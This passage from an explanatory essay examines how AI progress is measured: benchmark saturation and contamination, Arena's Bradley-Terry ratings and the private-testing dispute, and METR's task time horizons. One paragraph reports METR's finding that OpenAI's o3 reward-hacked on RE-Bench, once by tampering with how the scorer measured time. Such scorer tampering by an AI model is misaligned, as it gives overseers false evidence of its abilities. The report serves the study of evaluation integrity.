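Correcting a benchmark can raise scores without any change in the models. On the revised HLE, eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average. Digital Applied reports that all models' FrontierMath scores also rose, while their ranking stayed broadly the same. A forecaster who joined the old scores to the new ones would mistake the effect of the corrections for progress in the models.

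*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines how common saturation is across 60 text benchmarks. For each one, the paper divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much it could vary by chance. It converts this ratio, R, into an index, e^(−R²), which is close to 1 when the leading models are too close to tell apart. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, a level the paper classes as high or very high saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five, though the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own.

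The count of 29 depends heavily on how the study adjusts for benchmark size. Some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and to keep size from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculated chance variation as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions. For example, if the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a 2,500-question test, the index is about 0.90 (very high saturation) when the test counts as 50 questions, but about 0.006 (very low) when all 2,500 count. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full numbers, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, but their ranking by saturation changed little. The study is therefore more reliable on which benchmarks are most saturated than on how many are saturated.

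If a test is valid, saturation, with scores near the top, can mean that models have mastered the task. But the test can no longer be used to measure further improvement.

### Contamination, tuning and cheating

A high score may also come from something other than the ability a test is meant to measure. Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies, get into a model's training data, and the model can then remember answers instead of working them out. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by comparing models' results on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, with their results on more than a thousand new problems of similar style and difficulty. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the leading models showed little sign of a drop.

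Keeping a test private helps only if developers can't see it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and has the questions and solutions for all but 50 of them. Outsiders can't rule out from the score alone that OpenAI trained on the problems it has, though having them isn't evidence that it did. A model with web search may also find answers online during the test. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on HLE, it blocked known sources that discuss the exam, had another model review the transcripts, and marked answers wrong if Mythos Preview had looked them up.

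Developers can also tune a model to a test without using any of its questions, by training it on similar ones. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, found that newer language models scored higher on MMLU and GSM8K than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. But when the researchers gave all the models the same extra training on the relevant kind of task, the newer models' advantage disappeared. Much of the apparent progress on these tests had therefore come from this kind of training.

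Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. This could be because developers can tune a model for a familiar type of test without seeing the questions. But only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

A model can also get credit without doing the task by exploiting the scorer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. When asked to make a program faster in one task, o3 tampered with how the scorer measured time. On another set of tasks, METR found such behaviour in fewer than 1% of runs. Cheating was probably more common on RE-Bench because models could see how the scoring worked.

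Scorers can also reject correct answers. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified checks software repairs automatically by running tests. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that some of these tests reject repairs that work.

### Whether tests measure what their labels suggest

Even an honest score on an error-free test needs interpretation. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review covered conference papers up to 2024, so it may have missed tests that companies released elsewhere. Later benchmarks include more tests built from paid work.

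For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers said it measured, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They excluded four saturated benchmarks and four with formatting problems, then compared how the other 48 ranked the models. If two tests both measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly, and their rankings should agree more with each other than with those from a test of something else.

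Tests of the same capability ranked models fairly similarly. But reasoning tests agreed about as well with knowledge tests as with one another, so a separate "reasoning" score may add little information. Safety tests agreed much less. For tests of bias, or of whether models refuse harmful requests, the correlation between two rankings was often close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore look good or bad on bias depending on which test it reported.

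When Desai and colleagues analysed the format of tests together with the concept they were labelled as measuring, a shared format was about twice as strongly associated with agreement between tests as a shared label.

BBQ, a widely used bias test, shows that a benchmark's label can be misleading. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning test scores than with scores on other bias tests.

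Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement does not prove that the tests are bad. "Bias" may cover several different things that each need their own test, and many benchmark makers describe their target so loosely that it is hard to tell whether they are measuring the same thing. Either way, the tests do not provide a reliable single number for bias.

### The case for scores, and the cost of replacing tests

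Benchmarks are still useful for choosing between models. Anyone can read the published scores, and a computer can usually mark the answers, so a benchmark is much cheaper than a trial with human workers. Tests of long tasks can be expensive, however. For example, GPT-6 Astra's run with the standard ARC-AGI-3 software cost $26,000.

Model rankings are also broadly similar across benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks and found a positive rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks, with an average of 0.79. Together with the fairly stable ranking after the FrontierMath corrections, this supports using scores to separate strong models from weak ones. Scores are less useful for choosing between two closely matched models, whose order can easily depend on the test or the setup.

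Defenders can also reply that saturation is a normal part of testing. Teachers give harder exams to older pupils, and that doesn't make the earlier exams useless. AI researchers also introduce harder tests as models improve. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, later helped create HLE. Epoch AI has added a harder benchmark to FrontierMath. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model gets one try at each problem and can spend at most $300 and three days on it. Epoch AI notes that the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released in October 2026 solved many of these problems, and that published solutions may end up in the training data of later models.

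Replacing old benchmarks with new ones keeps it possible to compare current models, but it interrupts the long series of comparable measurements needed for a technology law like Moore's law. The transistor remained the unit for Moore's law for decades, but nobody has a rule for converting MMLU scores into HLE scores, and Lee sees no obvious way to compare scores across benchmarks.

Models scored on both an old test and a new one give only limited help in linking the two, because developers usually introduce a new test when the old one can no longer separate the best models. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, close to the ceiling, but 2.7% on HLE, and Phan and colleagues warn that small differences between scores this low mean little. To put the tests on one scale, as composite indices do, statisticians have to assume how ability translates into a score on each test.

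Comparing the pace of progress on two benchmarks requires an assumption about how their points relate. The best MMLU score that Lee reports rose by about 46 points between 2020 and 2025, while the best HLE score rose by about 66 points between early 2025 and November 2026. The larger and quicker rise on HLE does not show that progress accelerated, because nobody knows how many HLE points equal one MMLU point.

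## Elo and other head-to-head ratings

In a head-to-head rating, judges compare two AI models' answers and pick the better one, and a statistical method turns many of these choices into one number for each model. Chess organisations have long rated players from their results in a similar way. A head-to-head rating needs no answer key and has no maximum score.

### From strengths to ratings

The mathematics comes from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each player a positive number, its strength, and assumes that the chance of choosing either of two options is proportional to its strength, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains. If A and B have strengths s_A and s_B, then

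P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

and the odds that A wins are s_A / s_B. A player with strength 3 beats a player with strength 1 three times for every loss, or 75% of the time. A third player with strength 6 has odds of 6 to 1 against the weakest player and 2 to 1 against the middle one.

An Elo rating is the logarithm of strength, stretched and shifted into convenient numbers:

R = 400 · log₁₀(s) + constant

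The constant cancels when one rating is subtracted from another, so only the gap matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

| Gap in rating | Odds | Expected win rate of the higher-rated player |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1.8 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 400 points | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 1,200 points | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The traditional Elo system adjusts two players' ratings after every game, so recent games count for more. This suits people, whose skill changes, but a fixed version of an AI model does not improve between games.

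### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known ratings of AI models come from Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe how it works in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). A visitor types any request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

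Arena first used the traditional Elo method, then switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes together, which means finding the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It gives extra weight to pairings that came up rarely, because it does not show all models equally often. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and that Glicko, a system used in e-sports, was more consistent when the numbers differed.

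Voters also respond to presentation. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added differences in length and formatting to the rating calculation, to estimate their effect on votes separately from the models' ratings. They measured the difference in length as a share of the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). Length was the most important style factor. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

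This adjustment can also remove real quality, since an answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate length from quality. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes the company's rival leaderboard, which also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

### What the scale measures

Bradley-Terry strength is a ratio scale of winning odds. A player with zero strength would never win, and doubling a player's strength doubles its odds against every opponent. Elo ratings form an interval scale, on which a 100-point gap corresponds to the same odds anywhere on the list. The scale has no built-in ceiling, because a new model can always beat the current leader more than half the time.

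Ratings can also compare models that have never played each other. If today's model has played last year's, and last year's has played its predecessor, the formula places all three on one scale. This gives ratings an advantage over benchmarks, which researchers have to replace when scores approach the maximum.

Comparisons also seem to be more stable than judgments of whether an answer is good enough. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

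The zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction, so a model rated 1,500 is not 50% better than one rated 1,000. The 500-point gap means only that the higher-rated model should win about 18 times for each loss.

A ratio of odds is also different from a ratio of skill. If two sprinters average 10.0 and 10.1 seconds over 100 metres, and each sprinter's times vary from race to race with a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds, the faster one would win about 92% of their races. A 1% difference in speed would therefore give odds of nearly 12 to 1. If their times varied twice as much, the odds would fall to about 3 to 1 with the same difference in average speed.

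### Leading ratings in late 2026

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard, based on 9.2 million votes. The table shows some of their ratings and the leader's expected win rate against each model, calculated with the Elo formula.

| Model | Rating | Expected win rate of Gemini 4 Carbon against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,527 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,520 | 51.0% |
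| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,507 | 52.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,503 | 53.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,502 | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 62.8% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 78.2% |

Gaps this small make the order at the top uncertain, so Arena publishes a range of possible ranks for each model alongside its position. Chen, Zheng and Zhu also cite Huang and colleagues' finding that removing a handful of votes can change which model comes first.

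Claude Opus 4.6 joined the leaderboard in February 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Nine months later it was level with Fable 5.2, a much newer model from the same company, and the best model on the list would beat Opus 4.6 in only about 53 of 100 votes. But Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Fable 5.2 first of 74 models on a task-based index. On Arena's leaderboard for agents, which carry out longer jobs with tools, Fable 5.2 was first and Gemini 4 Carbon fourth, as 杨 (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*. A forecaster who had only the first leaderboard might conclude that progress had almost stopped.

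Rating gaps between good models may be small partly because of what people ask. Arena describes its text leaderboard as a test of everyday chat, and many everyday requests are too easy to separate two good models. In November 2025, Arena classed only 5.5% of its prompts as expert-level. If one model won 90% of the votes on those prompts and half the votes on everything else, it would win 52.2% overall, which is a lead of about 15 points, compared with about 382 points on the expert prompts alone. Easy prompts can therefore keep the gaps small however much models improve, even though the rating scale has no ceiling.

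A rating has meaning only for a particular pool of opponents, prompts and voters. Fable 5.2 was rated 1,502 for text but 1,271 on a leaderboard for building 3D scenes, where it came first, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026). These ratings cannot show whether it was better at text or at 3D scenes, because the two scales have different zeros and different opponents.

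The pool also changes over time. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, which brought in longer and harder prompts. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model the visitor had been using. Arena corrected for both biases, but ratings from 2023 and 2026 still summarise different mixes of requests.

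### Chess engines

The best chess programs, called engines, draw nearly every game against each other from the normal starting position because they rarely make a mistake serious enough to lose. This makes them hard to rate, even though chess seems ideal for ratings because its rules define who wins. Organisers of engine tournaments therefore start games from unbalanced openings, in which one side already has an advantage, and let each engine play both sides. A stronger engine wins more often with the advantage and draws more often when at a disadvantage.

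The choice of opening can greatly change the measured gap between two engines. Suppose one engine wins 2 of 100 games from the normal position and draws the rest. With a draw counted as half a win, it scores 51%, which corresponds to a lead of 7 Elo points. From unbalanced openings, the same engine might win 30 games, draw 65 and lose 5 against the same opponent, for a score of 62.5% and a lead of 89 points.

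Someone who counts only the normal starting position as real chess could reasonably use the 7-point gap to predict results in normal games. But that gap would be a poor measure of how much an engine's play had improved, because the engine could become much better at finding strong moves in difficult positions and still draw nearly every normal game.

Hard prompts in Arena, like unbalanced openings in chess engine matches, reveal differences that ordinary use hides. But the size of those differences depends on which prompts the operators select.

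### The dispute over private testing

A public rating also gives companies a target. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million Arena comparisons involving 243 models and found that Arena let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on Arena.

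Choosing the best of several results inflates a rating even if all the versions are equally good, because the top score is partly due to luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary elsewhere in the paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions.

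LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. They attributed the difference between the two identical copies to statistical noise, because the confidence intervals overlapped. They also objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. By their estimate, 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and this advantage would disappear as new votes came in after release.

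The size of the effect depends on how much the versions differ. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance alone produces a standard deviation of only about 6 points. The best of 50 identical models would then score about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena is right that fresh votes remove this luck, but if voters really do like some versions more than others, choosing the favourite still gives an advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a leaderboard should help developers find their best model, but that is true only to the extent that the version voters prefer is also more capable.

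Singh and colleagues also argued that companies could train on Arena's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena answered that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result does not show how much the Arena rating itself would rise. That objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that a developer can make a model better at Arena-style requests without making it much better in general.

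The two sides also disagreed about access to the data. LMArena objected to the paper's figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, whose weights anyone can download, and put it at 40.9%. One version of the paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for other open-weight models, or 38.6% in total, so little of that disagreement remains. Google and OpenAI together received an estimated 39.6% of the data.

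In September 2025, Arena began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes come in after release. This helps correct scores that were high by luck, but it doesn't stop developers from tuning models to voters' tastes.

### Cycles and unqualified judges

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that each competitor's strength is the same against every opponent, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must usually beat C. But real preferences can form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. One model may write the best code, another the clearest prose and a third the most careful medical advice, and voters who weigh these qualities differently may collectively prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

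No set of strengths can reproduce a cycle, because that would require s_A > s_B > s_C > s_A. If each model wins 60% of the votes against the next, and all pairings are equally common, the best fit gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pairing. If A meets B more often than it meets C, A's rating rises unless the operators correct for the imbalance. Chiang and colleagues note that confidence intervals can still be valid when the rating model is wrong. But those intervals describe the uncertainty in the best-fitting ratings, which may still predict particular pairings badly.

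Removing old models makes this assumption more important. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, while its official list named only 47 as retired. A comparison between a 2023 model and a 2026 model may then depend entirely on a chain of intermediate opponents that answered different kinds of prompts.

Another weakness is that many voters cannot tell which of two answers to a hard question is right. Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between Arena's voters and experts, but they used models and questions from 2023 and early 2024. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

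One model may always answer a question correctly while another always gets it wrong. If 20% of voters can tell which answer is right and the rest choose at random, the correct model wins 60% of the votes, which gives it a lead of just 70 Elo points. If the wrong answer is more polished and attracts 70% of the voters who cannot tell, the correct model wins only 44% and gets the lower rating. More votes would make the ratings more precise but would not correct this error. As models take on harder work, fewer voters will be able to check their answers.

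### When winning is the goal

For some purposes, the odds of winning are the right thing to measure, provided the test uses the same opponents and conditions as the real contest. A company that sells a chat assistant wants to know which of two versions its customers will choose, and blind votes by those customers measure this almost directly. Programs that compete at games or bid against each other in auctions can also be judged by their odds of winning.

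Most work has no opponent, and the result has to be good enough regardless of how another model would have done. A patient needs a correct diagnosis, but a vote between two wrong diagnoses still produces a winner. For such work, a win rate is an indirect measure of ability, and a model that wins ten times as often isn't necessarily ten times as useful. Item response theory, a related family of methods, replaces the opponent with a test question, but the result is still the odds of success on the chosen questions. A measure expressed in terms of the work itself, such as how long a task a model can complete, would be easier to interpret.

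## Task time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes skilled people, not how long it takes the model. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of time horizons against model release dates has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. A time horizon doesn't depend on which other models were tested, and it is expressed in familiar units, such as minutes and hours.

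### How METR measures a horizon

METR first asks contractors with an average of about five years of relevant experience to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as possible. The contractors generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times as the length of each task. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5.

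A task has to be a single piece of work that is hard to divide. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

The model then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check for passes that the model got by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

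P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Each model has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability of success is 0.5, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

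The same formula is easier to read as odds, because the odds of success are (h/t)^β. In March 2026, METR put h for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes, or just under 12 hours. The model's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so with β = 0.6 the calculation is

t = 719 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 71 minutes

| Length of task for a person | Odds that Opus 4.6 succeeds | Predicted success rate |
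|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 52 to 1 | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 71 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| 719 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 24 hours | 0.66 to 1 | 40% |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the horizon to a tenth of its length. The 50% level is a convention, chosen partly because higher levels are harder to measure. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks.

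A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. METR's curve would predict about 60% if attempts were independent. A user whose task fails once therefore has less to gain from trying again than a 50% success rate suggests.

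The horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is also misread as the time a model can work on its own. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in much less than eight hours. Such a model also could not do everything an experienced employee does in a day. METR's contractors come to each task without background, so they are closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to somebody who already knows the project.

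### Results since 2025

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to about 170 tasks and to models released since 2019. The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2, the oldest model, and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. That is a 1,500-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every seven months.

In January 2026, METR released a revised version with 228 tasks, adding longer ones and removing some flawed ones. With this version, growth in recent years looked faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, gives growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Those rates correspond to doubling times of about 3.6 and 7.6 months. The commentary forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers'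 computing budgets.

The newest models soon reached the limits of the revised test. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast from 14 January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

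The next month, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices on a more open-ended task. A time horizon has no maximum in principle, but a test suite whose longest tasks take about a day can saturate, as a percentage score can.

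*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update that METR published on 20 November 2026, added evidence from new evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. It also added tasks that require judgment, where models did worse than at programming. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

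One likely reason is that developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Choosing a good research direction is harder to reward, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tasks but said a fuller understanding would require much more work. Two kinds of judgment task are too few to establish how far models lag behind on judgment in general.

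### Why commentators compared the chart with Moore's law

The New York Times compared METR's chart with Moore's law, and the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared it with the Keeling Curve, the long record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide. On a logarithmic axis, the horizons of the leading models lie close to a straight line, so one number, the doubling time, summarises years of progress and gives a forecast. Minutes of human work also have a true zero, as transistor counts do.

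METR does not use release dates to calculate the horizons, so its method does not impose the exponential trend. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that, unlike a chart of Moore's law, this one shows statistical estimates rather than direct measurements of something physical. Anyone reproducing a horizon would have to choose tasks, time people and fit a curve, and could reasonably get a different answer.

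These choices affect the trend much less than they affect the individual horizons. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with different treatments of the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

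For long-range forecasts, the doubling time usually matters more than the starting level. Suppose the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon in February 2026 is correct. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, would take 3.8 more doublings, or about 14 months at 3.6 months per doubling and 27 months at seven. If the true horizon was only six hours, models would reach 167 hours one doubling time later. Thomas Kwa of METR, a main author on the 2025 paper, considers its most important results to be the long-run slope and the date when models reach one month, which the paper's trend put in 2030.

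An error that grows with task length would also change the slope. Kwa argues that the effect on the long-run trend is small, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. Suppose METR estimates the shortest tasks correctly but the longest at twice their true length, with the error growing steadily in between. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, but only 12.3 would be real, so correcting the error would raise a doubling time of seven months to 7.6.

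The same error has a larger effect on a doubling time measured over a short range of task lengths. If the whole error fell between one hour and 16 hours, four measured doublings would be three real ones, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 4.8 months. Kwa reports a similar concern from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 because people have not completed most of the longer tasks under timed conditions. The evidence for the seven-month trend is therefore stronger than the evidence for the recent acceleration.

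### Few long tasks, uncertain human times

In the March 2026 analysis, Alexander Barry of METR identifies task selection as the largest source of uncertainty. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. The confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, and more for the strongest models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Kwa admits having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

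A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and when Barry removed those tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the change came from RE-Bench, which contributes five tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems especially good at the kind of optimisation problem that RE-Bench contains. The fall may therefore reflect the model's strength on a few tasks rather than training on the public ones.

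A model's 50% time horizon can fall when its results improve, because of the shape of the fitted curve. Leading models occasionally fail tasks that take people less than 15 minutes, which makes the curve less steep. When Barry changed all those failures to successes, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. Without the failures on easy tasks, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% earlier.

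METR also often lacks a reliable measurement of how long tasks take humans. For 29% of the tasks, it uses an expert's estimate because it has no valid timed attempts. Barry estimates that 80% of single attempts are within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are more likely to have overestimated lengths, because that group includes any six-hour task that METR mistakes for a 20-hour one and omits any 20-hour task that it mistakes for a six-hour one. One attempt to correct for this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40% on average, though Barry stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

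Other corrections would raise the horizons. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, partly because contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if someone works for six hours without finishing, that may still be evidence that the task takes more than six hours. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28–47%.

There is also no standard person to time. Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors. If they were twice as fast on every task, using their times would halve each model's horizon. METR can keep the trend meaningful by recruiting similar people each time, but it may not always manage this. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that stronger contractors had worked on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

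### Equal multiples and unequal steps

On METR's chart, a rise from three minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two are equally hard for AI. They used results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks, and replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve:

log-odds of success = α − β · f(log₂ t)

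Here α is the model's ability and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. All the models share the same f, so it describes the tasks rather than any one model. It could take any shape as long as difficulty did not fall as human time rose. In METR's version, f is a straight line.

The fitted curve was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes. A task that took people 25 minutes was hardly any harder for the models than one that took three. Once a model could do the shorter tasks in this range, it could do many of the longer ones, so a small improvement in ability could multiply its horizon several times. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

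To check that they were not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian trained their versions on some groups of tasks and predicted the results on others. The new versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the curves were almost the same, so the study barely changes recent horizons. But it weakens the assumption that a doubling means the same thing everywhere, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than METR has tested.

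Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so an exponential rise in time horizons may reflect this human pattern more than how AI improves.

Suppose each extra interacting part in a faulty program doubles the time a person needs to repair it. If a program with one part takes an hour, a program with five parts takes 16 hours. A model that can handle one more part each year improves at a constant rate when measured by the number of parts, but its time horizon doubles every year. The exponential growth comes entirely from the way human repair time increases with the number of parts.

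Lewis gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 719 minutes, about 2.5 times as long. If we count each doubling of human time as one step in difficulty, Opus 4.6 is about 1.3 steps ahead. We can't tell from the two horizons whether Opus 4.6 is 2.5 times as capable or only slightly better.

METR's own formula fits this argument because it measures difficulty as the logarithm of human time. A model's ability on that scale is log h, which has risen roughly in a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated the models' abilities without converting them into human time. After they shifted and stretched the scale, the abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The same test results therefore show roughly steady progress when ability is measured as log h, and exponential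 progress when it is measured in human time.

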